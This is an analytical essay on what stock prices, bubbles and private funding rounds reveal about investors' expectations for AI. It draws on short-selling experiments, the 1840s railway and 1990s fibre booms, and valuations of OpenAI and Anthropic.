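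The reports list only shares that a manager owns, so a fund could have offset its technology holdings with short sales. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' returns, which moved as if the holdings had not been offset. However, their sample is small, and they present the study as a description rather than a test of any theory. Tiger Management was among the managers who did resist technology shares. It had the least exposure to them of the large funds and did not survive until the crash.

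Investors can ride a bubble whether or not short selling is limited, so even the prices of large chip companies could partly reflect buying by investors who think the shares are too expensive but expect to sell in time.

### What the prices implied about the internet

Few internet companies made profits in 1999, so most had no earnings to compare with their share prices. In *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, Ofek and Richardson instead estimated what each company would earn on its revenue with the profit margin of a similar older business. To justify the prices, those earnings would have had to grow several times as fast as those of the fastest-growing 2% of companies over the previous 40 years. According to Brunnermeier and Nagel's summary of the estimates, investors would also have had to accept a return of 0% for decades. Ofek and Richardson call this a strong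 but circumstantial case against the market's rationality.

The people who expected the internet to change the economy were nonetheless right. Roughly one person in twenty used it in 1999, and about two in three did by the early 2020s. Online shopping grew from under 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to about 15% in 2023. In dollars, online sales rose roughly fortyfold, or about 17% a year.

That was still too slow for many of the people who bought at the top. Suppose someone paid 100 times a company's normal earnings in 2000, wanted a return of 10% a year, and expected the shares to sell for 20 times earnings in 2020. The company's earnings would have had to grow by 19% a year for 20 years, without new shares diluting the owner's stake or newcomers taking customers. Newcomers such as Google, which listed its shares in 2004, and Facebook, which began that year, took a great many customers.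 Amazon became one of the most valuable companies in the world, but only after its shares had fallen by more than 90%. Cisco's shares did not regain their March 2000 price until December 2025.

The prices also gave no usable date for any of this. The internet index fell from 1,030 on 1 March 2000 to 430 on 30 April. Hardly anything about the internet's future changed in those two months, but anyone who read the index as a forecast would have had to conclude that the technology was years further off.

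## Experiments with short selling: trading bans, a rule pilot and a lending trial

Palm and the internet companies were extreme cases, and most shares never become that hard to short. To measure the bias in ordinary shares, one could compare the later returns of those that are expensive to borrow and those that are cheap to borrow, but this can mislead. A borrow fee rises when many people want to short a share, and they often have good reason to expect a fall. If the price then drops, the short sellers may simply have been right about the business. To find out whether obstacles to shorting had kept the price too high, economists look for cases in which shorting became easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects.

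### A fund that lent its shares at random

Kaplan, Moskowitz and Sensoy (2010) ran the trial reported in *The Effects of Stock Lending on Security Prices* with an anonymous fund manager that held more than $15bn of shares in small and medium-sized companies. The manager had never lent its shares because it feared that lending would push their prices down. The economists identified the shares that were expensive to borrow and randomly chose which of them the manager would offer to lend. The expected lending fees averaged 7.3% a year in the first phase of the trial and 4.1% in the second.

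The first phase began on 5 September 2008, with 32 companies' shares available to borrow and 20 withheld. It lasted less than two weeks, because the manager recalled the loans as the financial crisis worsened. The second ran from June to September 2009, with 19 available and 9 withheld. The manager insisted on lending a few of the most lucrative shares, but excluding them did not change the results.

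The extra supply lowered borrow fees by roughly two to three percentage points a year compared with the withheld shares. If Miller was right that obstacles to shorting inflate prices, the lent shares should have lagged behind the withheld ones. In the first phase the lent shares fell by an average of 0.26% a day, compared with 0.72% for the withheld shares. In the second phase the lent shares did better again, by 0.13% a day. Neither gap was statistically significant. When the manager recalled its loans in 2008, the lent shares should have recovered, but they did slightly worse than the others.

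Kaplan and colleagues combined the phases and could rule out, at the 5% significance level, that lending lowered returns by more than 0.03% a day, or about 2.5% over the 82 trading days of the second phase. They conclude that the results are largely inconsistent with Miller's theory.

That conclusion is too strong, because the trial made only a small change to the supply of shares. The loans averaged about 1% of each company's shares, and short sellers had already shorted 14% to 22% of the shares in the companies on offer. In the worked example of the AI company priced at $1,434bn, adding 1% to the supply of shares would lower the marginal buyer's probability from 42% to 41.9% and the price by about 0.15%. A trial with a few dozen companies could not detect a change that small. The trial shows that a moderate fall in borrow fees makes little difference to the price of a share that many people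 are already shorting, but not what happens to a price when nobody can short at all.

### Lifting the uptick rule for a third of large American shares

From 1938, investors could short a share on the New York Stock Exchange only at a price above the last trade, or at the same price if the last price change had been a rise. This was called the uptick rule, and Nasdaq had a looser version. In July 2004 the SEC announced a test of both rules. It ranked the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American companies, by trading volume within each exchange and exempted every third one from the rules. The exemption began on 2 May 2005, and the SEC abolished the rules for all shares in July 2007.

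The test was much larger than the lending trial, and the results were similar. According to the SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), exempt shares on the older exchanges lagged the others by 0.24% on the first day. The gap did not last, and there was none on Nasdaq. Over six months the exempt shares returned slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

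After the rule was lifted, short sellers traded more in the exempt shares, but the number of shares they had sold and not yet bought back was about the same as in other companies. The uptick rule had apparently delayed pessimists by minutes but had not stopped them from taking the positions they wanted. Traders knew about the change nine months ahead, so they could have made some of the adjustment before the exemption began.

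The average can hide a large effect on a few companies, and two later analyses suggest it did. Gustavo Grullon and two co-authors reported in 2015 that the exemption lowered prices, especially those of small companies. *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma, 2017) examined 11 traits that had predicted high or low returns, such as rapid growth in a company's assets or the issue of many new shares. For each trait, an investor could have bought the tenth of companies with the highest predicted returns and shorted the tenth with the lowest. During the test, this strategy earned 0.72 percentage points a month less among exempt shares than among the others (8.64 points a year). The entire difference came from the companies the investor would have shorted.

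Removing the rule apparently reduced overpricing. Chu and colleagues found a stronger effect in small companies and in those that the rule had restricted most, and the effect disappeared when the SEC exempted all companies. They found no effect when they ran the same test on the same companies in years outside the pilot. Still, an effect of more than 8% a year is surprisingly large for a rule that left short sellers' total positions unchanged. Only five of the 11 traits showed a significant effect when tested separately. The published list of exempt companies may also have drawn extra attention to them, although exempt Nasdaq companies received the same publicity and showed no such effect.

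The test may also have understated the rule's effect. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2008), in *Unshackling Short Sellers*, found that when the SEC repealed the rule in 2007, short selling increased markedly even in companies that were already exempt. They suggest that traders who short many companies' shares at once, for example to bet against a whole index, had found it awkward when the rule applied to only some of those companies. They found no sign that the repeal destabilised prices.

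### The bans of 2008

During the financial crisis, the SEC went much further than the uptick rule. On the evening of 18 September 2008 it banned short sales in 797 financial companies, except by market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell. The ban ended on 8 October. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) matched 665 of these companies with others of similar size and trading volume that investors could still short. Short selling fell by about 77% in the largest companies covered by the ban.

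On the first day of the ban, the banned shares rose 6.68% and the matched shares rose 3.48%. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is consistent with Miller's prediction, but it could also reflect the Treasury's plan to rescue the banks, which was announced the same day. If the ban had inflated prices, they should have dropped back when short selling resumed. Instead, the banned shares went on to beat the matched ones by about 30% by the end of the year, which Boehmer and colleagues attribute to government support.

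To avoid this overlap, they looked separately at 62 companies that joined the list later, many of them industrial companies with a lending business, such as General Electric and IBM. Their shares got no lift on the day of the announcement or afterwards, and did worse than the matched shares throughout the ban. Many of these companies were large, though, and pessimists who could not short a large company's shares could usually buy put options on them.

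*Price Inflation and Wealth Transfer during the 2008 SEC Short-Sale Ban* (Harris, Namvar and Phillips, 2013) reached a different answer. It used the prices of shares outside the ban to estimate what the banned shares would otherwise have cost, allowing for hopes of rescue money, and estimated that the ban inflated prices by 10% to 12%. The inflation was concentrated in companies without listed options and was negligible in those with them. The absence of a lift among companies like General Electric is therefore compatible with a large effect on smaller companies without options.

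Part of the 10% to 12% inflation probably had another cause. Among companies whose shares had fallen in the six months before the ban, the inflation disappeared within two weeks of the ban ending, as Miller's theory would predict. Among companies whose shares had risen, it lasted until at least the end of 2008, almost three months after the ban ended. The estimate also depends on the usual relationships between share prices holding steady during one of the worst crises in the market's history. Harris and colleagues found their model accurate before and after the ban, but they could not check it during the ban.

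Many other countries did not announce short-selling bans and bank rescues together, which helps separate the effects of the two. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) uses daily data on about 17,000 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. In the countries outside the United States that banned only the shorting of financial companies, a full ban made no detectable difference to returns. A ban on naked shorting, where the seller has not borrowed the share first, was associated with slightly lower returns in one of two tests. Lower returns are the opposite of what Miller predicted, but they fit the model of Bai, Chang and Wang, in which buyers pay less because bad news is harder to find out about. Beber and Pagano also found that prices absorbed bad news more slowly under a ban, as Diamond and Verrecchia expected.

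The main weakness of the bans as experiments is that regulators banned shorting where they feared a collapse. If the affected shares were about to fall further than others, that fall could hide any lift the ban gave to their prices. Battalio, Mehran and Schultz (2012) found in *Market Declines* that the American ban failed to slow the fall in financial shares. By Harris and colleagues' figures, the companies it covered lost 18% of their combined value while it was in force, compared with 14% for other companies.

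All these bans were also temporary. By law, the SEC's emergency order could last at most thirty days, so traders knew that short sellers would soon return. An optimist has little reason to pay far above everyone else's estimate for a share whose price will probably be corrected within a month. Optimists face no such deadline when they buy shares in a private company that nobody can short for ten years.

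### Hong Kong's list and comparisons between shares

Hong Kong's rule changes were permanent. Investors there can short only the companies on a list that the stock exchange updates. In 2007, Eric Chang, Joseph Cheng and Yinghui Yu studied additions to the list and found that the shares fell by around 5% in about two weeks after shorting became possible. The drop was larger for companies that investors disagreed about more, as Miller would expect.

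However, the exchange chooses which companies to add. If it tends to add companies after a burst of heavy trading, their shares might have fallen anyway. It is also odd that, as Kaplan and colleagues note, prices did not react significantly when the exchange announced the additions. Owners who understood that short sellers were coming should have sold at once. Owners may not have been paying attention, which would fit the idea that optimists hold the overpriced shares.

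Other economists have compared many shares without relying on a rule change. In the 1920s and 1930s, brokers lent shares to one another on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and newspapers printed the fees. Charles Jones and Owen Lamont used these records for 1926 to 1933 in a 2002 paper. Shares that had just appeared on the lending list were highly priced and then returned 1% to 2% a month less than others of similar size. If returns that poor lasted a year, the prices must have started about 13% to 27% too high. Shorting the shares would have been profitable even after fees. But shares joined the list when many people wanted to short them, so the low returns also reflect whatever the short sellers knew about the companies.

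In 2007, Lauren Cohen, Karl Diether and Christopher Malloy used changes in fees and in the number of shares on loan to tell when more people wanted to borrow a share and when more owners wanted to lend it. For example, if the fee and the number of loans both rise, demand must have gone up. Prices responded significantly to shifts in demand but not to shifts in supply, which agrees with the lending trial.

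Miller's theory also requires disagreement. Diether, Malloy and Scherbina measured it in 2002 by how far apart analysts' forecasts of a company's profits were. The fifth of companies with the widest spread of forecasts returned about 9.5% a year less than the fifth with the narrowest, and the gap was largest among small companies. This fits the idea that optimists had paid too much, but Timothy Johnson showed in 2004 that the same pattern could arise without any mispricing in companies with debt. Their shareholders keep the gains if the company does well but can lose no more than they invested if it does badly. Uncertainty therefore raises the value of the shares today and lowers their average return afterwards.

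One study found the opposite relationship. John Doukas, Chansog Kim and Christos Pantzalis argued in 2006 that a wide spread of forecasts mixes real disagreement with uncertainty that all the analysts share. When they tried to isolate the disagreement, companies with more of it earned higher returns, as if investors wanted compensation for a risk. The result therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure disagreement, which is a reason not to rely on the 9.5% figure.

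Rodney Boehme, Bartley Danielsen and Sorin Sorescu thought earlier studies had tested only half of the theory at a time, so in a 2006 paper they sorted companies both by how much investors disagreed about them and by how hard their shares were to short. Only companies with both features were clearly overvalued. This explains much of the difference between the experiments' results. The average company in the uptick test was easy to short and probably not very controversial, so lifting the rule hardly affected its price. The effects appeared in small companies, companies without options, and companies that already looked overpriced.

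### How large the bias is likely to be

Most shares are easy to borrow. The broker's list that Boehmer and colleagues used for September 2008 named about 5,300 companies whose shares clients could short without restriction, the vast majority of those listed. For such shares, limits on shorting probably raise the price by no more than about 2%. In the uptick test, the first-day gap was 0.24% and did not last. The results of the lending trial rule out an effect much larger than 2.5%, even for shares that cost several per cent a year to borrow. An easy-to-borrow share can still be badly overpriced, but mainly for other reasons, such as informed investors choosing to ride a boom, as they did in 1999.

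For shares that are hard to borrow and that investors disagree about, a reasonable range for overpricing is 5% to 30%. The low end comes from Hong Kong and the high end from the years 1926 to 1933, while the estimate for the American ban is 10% to 12%. All these estimates have flaws, most of which probably make the overpricing look larger than it was. But the range can be too low for a new listing, as with Palm, whose shares at one point cost 41% more than the same payoff assembled from options.

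The table applies these ranges to the example in which the average investor gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, which makes the company worth $1,110bn. The last column shows the probability an observer would infer from the inflated price.

| Kind of asset | Ways to bet against it | Likely overpricing | Probability inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed chip and cloud companies | Cheap short sales, many options | 0% to 2% | 30% to 31% |
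| Newly listed AI developers with a small float | Scarce shares to borrow, few options at first | 5% to 30%, sometimes more | 32% to 42% or higher |
| Private AI companies and compute contracts | Hardly any | Unknown | Unknown |

Government bonds belong with the large listed companies, since investors can short them cheaply and in huge amounts. A listed AI developer may move from the second row towards the first as options begin trading and lock-ups end, so its price should become better evidence even if the price stays the same.

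None of the experiments resembles a private company's shares or a contract for computing power. In most of them, pessimists could already short the shares or expected to be able to within weeks. Hong Kong comes closest, since investors there could not short a company until the exchange added it to the list, but most of the companies were established businesses with public accounts and years of trading. If optimists can bid freely for a private AI company, its price is probably inflated at least as much as that of a hard-to-borrow share, because investors disagree strongly about AI and no date is set for shorting to begin.

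## Railways in the 1840s and fibre networks in the 1990s

The short-selling experiments tracked prices for weeks or months, which is too short to show whether a forecast about a new technology came true. Two older booms allow that check. British investors funded thousands of miles of railway in the 1840s, and American investors funded long-distance fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Both technologies eventually spread about as widely as their supporters had hoped, but many of the investors lost most of their money.

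An investor in a new technology can be wrong about whether it works, how fast demand for it grows, how much money it earns, and who earns that money. The last three are mistakes about profits.

### What railway investors expected

Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to buy land from unwilling owners, so official records show how the boom grew. Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845. Parliament approved 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked at about £44m in 1847, when the whole national budget was about £50m. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

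Hardly anyone at the time asked how much revenue all these lines would need. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, inferred a figure from what people planned to spend and the return they hoped for. Lines that Parliament had approved by August 1846 would take total investment past £200m by 1850. Enthusiasts expected a network of at least 20,000 miles, which at the usual estimate of £20,000 a mile would cost £400m. Shareholders talked constantly of 10% dividends. If running the trains used up a third of revenue, the revenue needed each year was

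0.10 × investment ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 0.15 × investment,

or £30m to £60m. Railways had earned £6m in 1845.

One incident suggests that share prices depended on the 10%. In August 1846 the chairman of the London and North Western Railway told shareholders that, in his personal opinion, the company could not keep up its dividend. Some left the meeting to sell, and the shares fell by about 5% within two days. Still, the £30m to £60m is an inference, and Odlyzko thinks investors would have been happy with the lower figure. Many buyers also planned to sell before the trains ran, like the speculators in Harrison and Kreps's theory, and may have had no opinion about revenue in 1850.

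### What the railways earned

| British railways | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| Actual, 1845 | £6m |
| Companies' own forecasts added together, for about 1851 | at least £24m |
| Needed by about 1850 for a 10% return on £200m | £30m |
| Needed by about 1850 for a 10% return on £400m | £60m |
| Actual, 1851 | £14.4m |
| Actual, 1905 | £109.4m |

Railway companies had invested £246m by 1850, so a 10% return would have required £37m a year. They earned less than half of that. Charlotte Brontë wrote at the end of 1849 that her railway shares, which had cost £50 and once reached £120, had fallen to £20 and might pay no dividend.

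The expectations of the 1840s were right about the eventual size of the railways and their profits, but decades too early. Enthusiasts had imagined 20,000 to 30,000 miles of track by about 1850, and the network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. In 1846 the merchant and member of Parliament James Morrison predicted that within 20 or 30 years railways might make yearly profits of £28m on an investment of £560m. Investment reached that level in 1872 and profits in 1875. Shareholders in the 1840s had been counting on £20m to £40m of profit by 1850, about 25 years too early. At an interest rate of 5%, profits that arrive 25 years late are worth only about 30% as much as profits that arrive on time.

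### Why the forecasts failed

Railway companies hired forecasters called traffic takers, who counted the coach passengers already travelling a route, doubled the number, and assumed that each would pay about two pence a mile. The method had worked well in the 1830s boom. Six lines that had forecast their revenue in 1836 were earning 80% of it by 1843, and by 1845 such forecasts were accurate to within 5% or 10%. Construction had cost twice the estimate, so the six lines earned 4.5% on their investment in 1843 instead of the promised 10.3%. But dividends were rising, and people deciding whether to buy in 1845 had recently seen the sceptics proved wrong. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) counts the 1830s boom as wildly speculative yet profitable for investors.

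Odlyzko then applied the traffic takers' method to the whole country. Tax records implied that passengers had travelled about 358 million miles by stage-coach in 1834. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives just under £6m a year, and goods traffic in its usual proportion adds about £3m. The method therefore gives a total of about £9m, but the forecasts for individual lines added up to at least £24m, most likely because rival lines had each counted the same travellers.

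Odlyzko concludes that ordinary arithmetic on public figures could have warned investors. That is somewhat unfair to them, since the £9m estimate was also wrong. Revenue in 1851 was 60% higher, mainly because goods traffic grew far more than the method allowed. But even an investor who had doubled the estimate would have seen that £30m was out of reach.

Limits on short selling cannot explain much of this error. There were many pessimists, and *The Times* published their warnings, but they argued about whether the country could afford the construction and rarely asked what the finished lines would earn. The science writer Dionysius Lardner came closest to answering that question in October 1846. He calculated that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27m a year to return even 5%, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He gave this about 200 words in an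 article of 25,000, and almost nobody in Britain followed it up. Miller's theory is about informed pessimists who cannot trade. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake about demand, the price can be badly wrong even when short selling is unrestricted.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days

In the late 1990s, executives at WorldCom, which owned the largest internet network, told audiences that traffic was doubling about every hundred days, or growing roughly 12-fold a year. Telecom companies and their investors used such figures to justify spending around $100bn on laying fibre across the country.

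Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, compared the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days with measurements. Traffic on the main American networks had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web first became popular, but then returned to doubling roughly once a year, as it had in the early 1990s. Monthly traffic rose from about 1,500 terabytes at the end of 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000. Doubling every hundred days would have brought it to about 37 million terabytes, more than a thousand times the real figure.

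Before the crash, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) had already put the growth of Internet traffic at about 100% a year. But Coffman and Odlyzko found that most people in the industry repeated the higher figure without asking for evidence. People also believed that users would quickly fill any new capacity. When the British academic network doubled its link to the United States in May 1998, its press release reported brisk use of the added capacity. The network's records show that traffic rose by less than a third, and that use of the link on working days fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%.

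Revenue was not proportional to traffic either. American internet connections earned less than $25bn in 2000, while the whole telephone industry earned about $300bn. Mobile phones carried only about 1,500 terabytes a month, a small fraction of the internet's traffic, but earned about twice as much as internet connections. An investor who forecast traffic perfectly could therefore still have greatly overestimated revenue.

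### Capacity deals and the collapse of 2001 and 2002

Fibre companies also sold capacity to one another. Under a contract called an indefeasible right of use, a carrier bought the right to use part of another carrier's cable, often for 20 years. The contracts made practical sense, since a company with a cable from New York to Chicago might need a route to Los Angeles. They also looked like independent evidence of demand, because an informed buyer had committed to paying for years.

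Some of the deals were swaps. Suppose two carriers sell each other 20 years of capacity for $100m, so that no money changes hands overall. If each company records the revenue at once but spreads the cost over 20 years, at $5m a year, each reports an extra $95m of profit in the first year. Global Crossing and Qwest, two of the largest builders, both made such swaps. The SEC later accused Qwest of fraudulently recording $3.8bn of revenue, much of it from capacity sales, and Qwest paid a $250m penalty without admitting the charge.

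Long leases caused a different problem at WorldCom. It had agreed to rent other carriers' lines for years and had to pay even when it had no traffic to put on them. Its accountants hid billions of dollars of these costs by recording them as investments.

The fibre builder 360networks went bankrupt in June 2001 and Global Crossing in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July 2002, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic kept doubling each year through 2000, and they attribute the crash to investors realising that capacity already built or under construction far exceeded demand.

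In both booms, companies counted the same demand more than once. Rival railways each expected to carry the same passengers, and rival fibre carriers each planned for the same traffic and then recorded sales to one another. A long contract for capacity is good evidence of demand only if the money behind it comes from customers outside the industry. This is also a sensible test for today's contracts for AI computing power.

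### Scoring the two booms

| What investors could get wrong | British railways | American fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the technology works | Right | Right |
| How fast demand grows | Wrong by about 25 years | Wrong, since traffic doubled yearly and not every hundred days |
| What it earns | Too high: under 5% on investment in 1872–75, against hopes of 10% | Too high: less than a tenth of telephone industry revenue in 2000 |
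| Who earns it | Mostly wrong: new lines took business from old ones, while lawyers and landowners did well | Mostly wrong: several builders went bankrupt, and later owners and online services used the cables cheaply |

Buying an established company gave little protection. The York and North Midland Railway, whose shares Charlotte Brontë owned, had paid a genuine 10% dividend before the boom. Its shareholders' inquiry blamed competing lines and unprofitable branches for the fall. Passengers gained from the extra lines, and people often defend the boom by saying that Britain at least got its railways. For *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked Odlyzko and the bubble historians William Quinn and John Turner about that defence and found them less positive.

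Neither boom supports using the amount people invest to predict when a technology will mature. Railway investors in 1846 acted as if the mature network would exist in about five years. An observer who treated their spending as a forecast would have correctly expected the country to be transformed, but 25 years too early.

However, these two cases are a biased sample. People remember these booms partly because railways and the internet succeeded, so both were nearly certain to be "right about the technology". Booms in technologies that failed would have a different entry in the first row. Both booms also ended in famous crashes, so they cannot show how often a boom ends well.

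### How often a sharp rise ends in a crash

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist, in the sense of an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested this by finding every case from 1928 to 2012 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases it found, 21 crashed, meaning that the shares fell 40% or more from some point in the next two years.

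| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | American cases | Share that crashed | Cases in other countries | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

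Even so, investors who bought after the shares had doubled did no worse than the market, on average, over the next two years. The industries that avoided a crash gained 46%, which made up for those that crashed. Software companies appear three times in the American list. Their shares rose another 128% in the two years after August 1978 and 42% in the two years after October 1992, but fell 36% in the two years after March 1999.

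Timing was difficult even in the cases that did crash. After first doubling, the shares rose another 30% on average over about six months before they peaked. A short seller who correctly identified the bubble would therefore have made a large loss at first, as short sellers of internet shares did in 1999.

The cases are not independent, since four of the 40 belong to the internet boom and several others to the late 1920s. The 80% figure is based on only 15 cases. The similar pattern abroad adds some support, although many foreign booms were part of the same worldwide booms. As a base rate, about half of industries whose shares have doubled this way suffer a crash within two years, compared with about one in seven in ordinary times.

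We can also learn little about a technology from a crash in its industry's shares. The industries that crashed after 1928 and 1929 include cars, chemicals and electric utilities, which all went on to change daily life. A crash doesn't show that an industry has built too much, either. Landoni and Wang (2025) argue in *AI Bubble*, updated in October 2026, that expensive shares and excessive investment are separate possibilities and that each needs its own evidence.

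### A boom and fall without irrational investors

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) showed that shares in a new technology can soar and collapse even if every investor is rational. In the model, nobody knows at first how much the technology will raise productivity. A few small companies try it, and everyone learns from the results. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts it.

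At first, a disappointment in the technology would hurt only a few small companies, and investors can offset that risk by owning many other shares. Once the whole economy is likely to depend on the technology, a disappointment would hurt nearly everyone at once. Investors cannot diversify away that risk, so they demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

The formula *P* = *D*/*r* shows how this can produce a peak. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5bn a year and want a return of 5%, so they value it at $100bn. Good results raise expected profit to $8bn, while the greater chance of adoption raises the required return to 6%. The value rises to $133bn. Further good results raise expected profit to $9bn, but adoption is now almost certain and investors want 10%. The value falls to $90bn, although expected profit has risen at every step.

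Nobody in the model expects the fall, because nobody knows in advance that the technology will succeed. People later pick out the successful technologies and see a bubble in each. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns like this in American data. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq index became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market, and its volatility tripled. Share prices reached their low in 2002, and American productivity then grew faster. They report a similar but less complete pattern for American railway shares up to 1857.

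If Pástor and Veronesi are right, a fall in AI shares could mean that investors now consider wide adoption almost certain, and so could be evidence for shorter AI timelines rather than longer ones.

### How to tell the two accounts apart

Profit forecasts during a crash provide the clearest test of why prices fell. In Pástor and Veronesi's account, prices fall because investors demand a higher return, so expected profits should still be rising. If investors had simply been too hopeful, expected profits should fall along with prices. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, ran this test on the internet crash and found that Nasdaq companies' profitability fell sharply as their prices collapsed. British railways in the 1840s don't fit Pástor and Veronesi's account either, since dividends fell along with share prices.

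Gutierrez and Ready also found a weakness in the theory itself. The fall in prices appears in the version of the model where the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Near that date, a little good news can move adoption from unlikely to certain, and the required return jumps. When they reran the model with its original settings but let adoption happen whenever it was worthwhile, risk rose gradually and prices climbed throughout. They could still produce a bubble with extreme settings that they consider implausible.

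The two accounts also differ over whether anyone could have predicted the fall. Rational investors should earn a fair return on average, and a higher one when risk has increased. But Greenwood and colleagues found that sharp price rises were followed by lower returns when they came with growing volatility, heavy issues of new shares and especially large gains among young companies. With so few cases, this evidence is suggestive at best, although some of the same signs also predicted lower returns abroad. Internet shares also fell around the ends of lock-ups, and nothing in Pástor and Veronesi's model would make them fall around a date known in advance.

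These tests favour overoptimism as the explanation for the internet boom, and Odlyzko's arithmetic favours the same explanation for British railways. They do not rule out rising risk as a partial cause, especially for companies that are easy to short.

AI shares may allow a new test. Gutierrez and Ready found in March 2026 that AI companies' share prices and profits were rising together. Landoni and Wang report that an index of semiconductor companies then fell about 24% between its June high and 19 October, well short of the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues call a crash. If analysts kept raising their profit forecasts for chip makers during those months, the fall would fit both Pástor and Veronesi's account and a correction of overpriced shares. Under Pástor and Veronesi's account, a rise in economy-wide risk should lower other shares too, though by less. The S&P 500 index of large American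 companies was still up for the year in October, supported by gains outside the chip industry, which counts somewhat against their account.

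## Private funding rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic

Chip makers' shares trade every day, and anyone who thinks they cost too much can short them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has no public share price. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had none until it listed in November 2026. When newspapers gave a value for either company, they usually took it from its latest funding round, a private sale of shares to investors the company had chosen.

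### How a round sets a price

A company raising money talks to a few investors, mostly venture capital funds and large asset managers, and agrees on a price per share with one or more of them, who lead the round. Other invited investors then decide how much to buy at that price. The post-money valuation is the price multiplied by the company's share count, which includes the new shares and usually the options set aside for future staff.

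An investor who thinks the price is too high can only decline to buy, and the valuation doesn't reflect that refusal. Investors generally can't borrow shares to sell short, because owners usually need the company's consent to transfer them. Outsiders may not know how many shares exist. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Allocations, a marketplace for private shares, noted that no authoritative count existed outside the company.

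Refusals to invest do affect the price if they leave the company short of money. In autumn 2026 OpenAI tried to raise at least $30bn at a valuation of $1,400bn. Listed AI shares then fell sharply, and OpenAI settled for up to $20bn at $1,250bn, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). Doubt therefore lowered the valuation by about 11%, even though nobody could short OpenAI. Private investors can see the share prices of similar listed companies, which pessimists do trade, so some of that pessimism reaches private prices.

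But the new valuation is based on the sale of a very small stake. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), OpenAI had raised $15bn by 12 November, which is 1.2% of the company at that valuation.

### Anthropic's round of May 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65bn at a post-money valuation of $965bn. On those figures the buyers received

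65 ÷ 965 = 6.7%

of the company, so each dollar they paid supported almost $15 of reported value. The owners of the other 93% did not have to find a buyer at that price.

*Anthropic stock*, which lists each class of shares on the marketplace Forge, shows that the test of the price was smaller still. Investors spent $59.5bn on new stock at the full price of $589.01 a share and the other $5.5bn on shares at $20.93 and $50.48. Those lower prices also appear in Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 rounds, so the buyers were probably using rights they had negotiated long before. At the full price, their shares would have cost $96bn. If the $965bn counts every share at $589.01, the shares issued in the round make up about 16% of the company, but those sold at the full price make up only 6.2%.

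Cloud companies had also committed $15bn of the total beforehand, so at most $50bn, enough for about 5% of the company, came from investors deciding that spring whether $965bn was a reasonable price.

Anthropic named almost 30 investment firms among the buyers. They range from Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which manage ordinary people's savings, to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund whose founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in 2024 that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The price alone does not show whether the least optimistic of these buyers expected transformative AI or just a very successful software company.

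### How protective terms inflate a valuation

A post-money valuation treats every share as if it were worth the same as the newest ones. These are usually preferred shares, which carry extra rights. If the company does well, their owners can convert them into ordinary shares. If the company sells for a low price, the owners can instead take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

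Suppose an investor pays $100m for 10% of a company, which gives a post-money valuation of $1,000m. The company has an equal chance of selling later for $1,400m or for $60m. In the good case the investor converts and receives $140m. In the bad case the investor takes the whole $60m. The investor receives $100m on average, so the price was fair, ignoring interest. But the company is worth $730m on average, so the post-money valuation overstates its value by 37%.

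Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, did a more elaborate version of this calculation for 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1bn. They used the companies' charters to work out what each class of share would receive at any sale price. In their model, a company's value moves at random until the company is sold or listed, on average four years later. The size of the movements is about what earlier research had found for start-ups. Gornall and Strebulaev then found the starting value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors had paid.

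The reported valuations of 135 private companies averaged 48% above their estimated fair value, and 14 were more than 100% above it. The price of the newest shares overstated the value of ordinary shares, which founders and staff usually hold, by 56%. At estimated fair value, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1bn.

In the 2017 version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev show how much each term matters for a company raising money at a $1bn valuation.

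| Terms of the new shares | Amount raised | Valuation overstates the company by |
|---|---|---|
| Money back if someone buys the company, ranking equally with earlier investors | $100m | 30% |
| The same terms | $400m | 14% |
| The same terms | $10m | 44% |
| Money back, ahead of all earlier investors | $100m | 36% |
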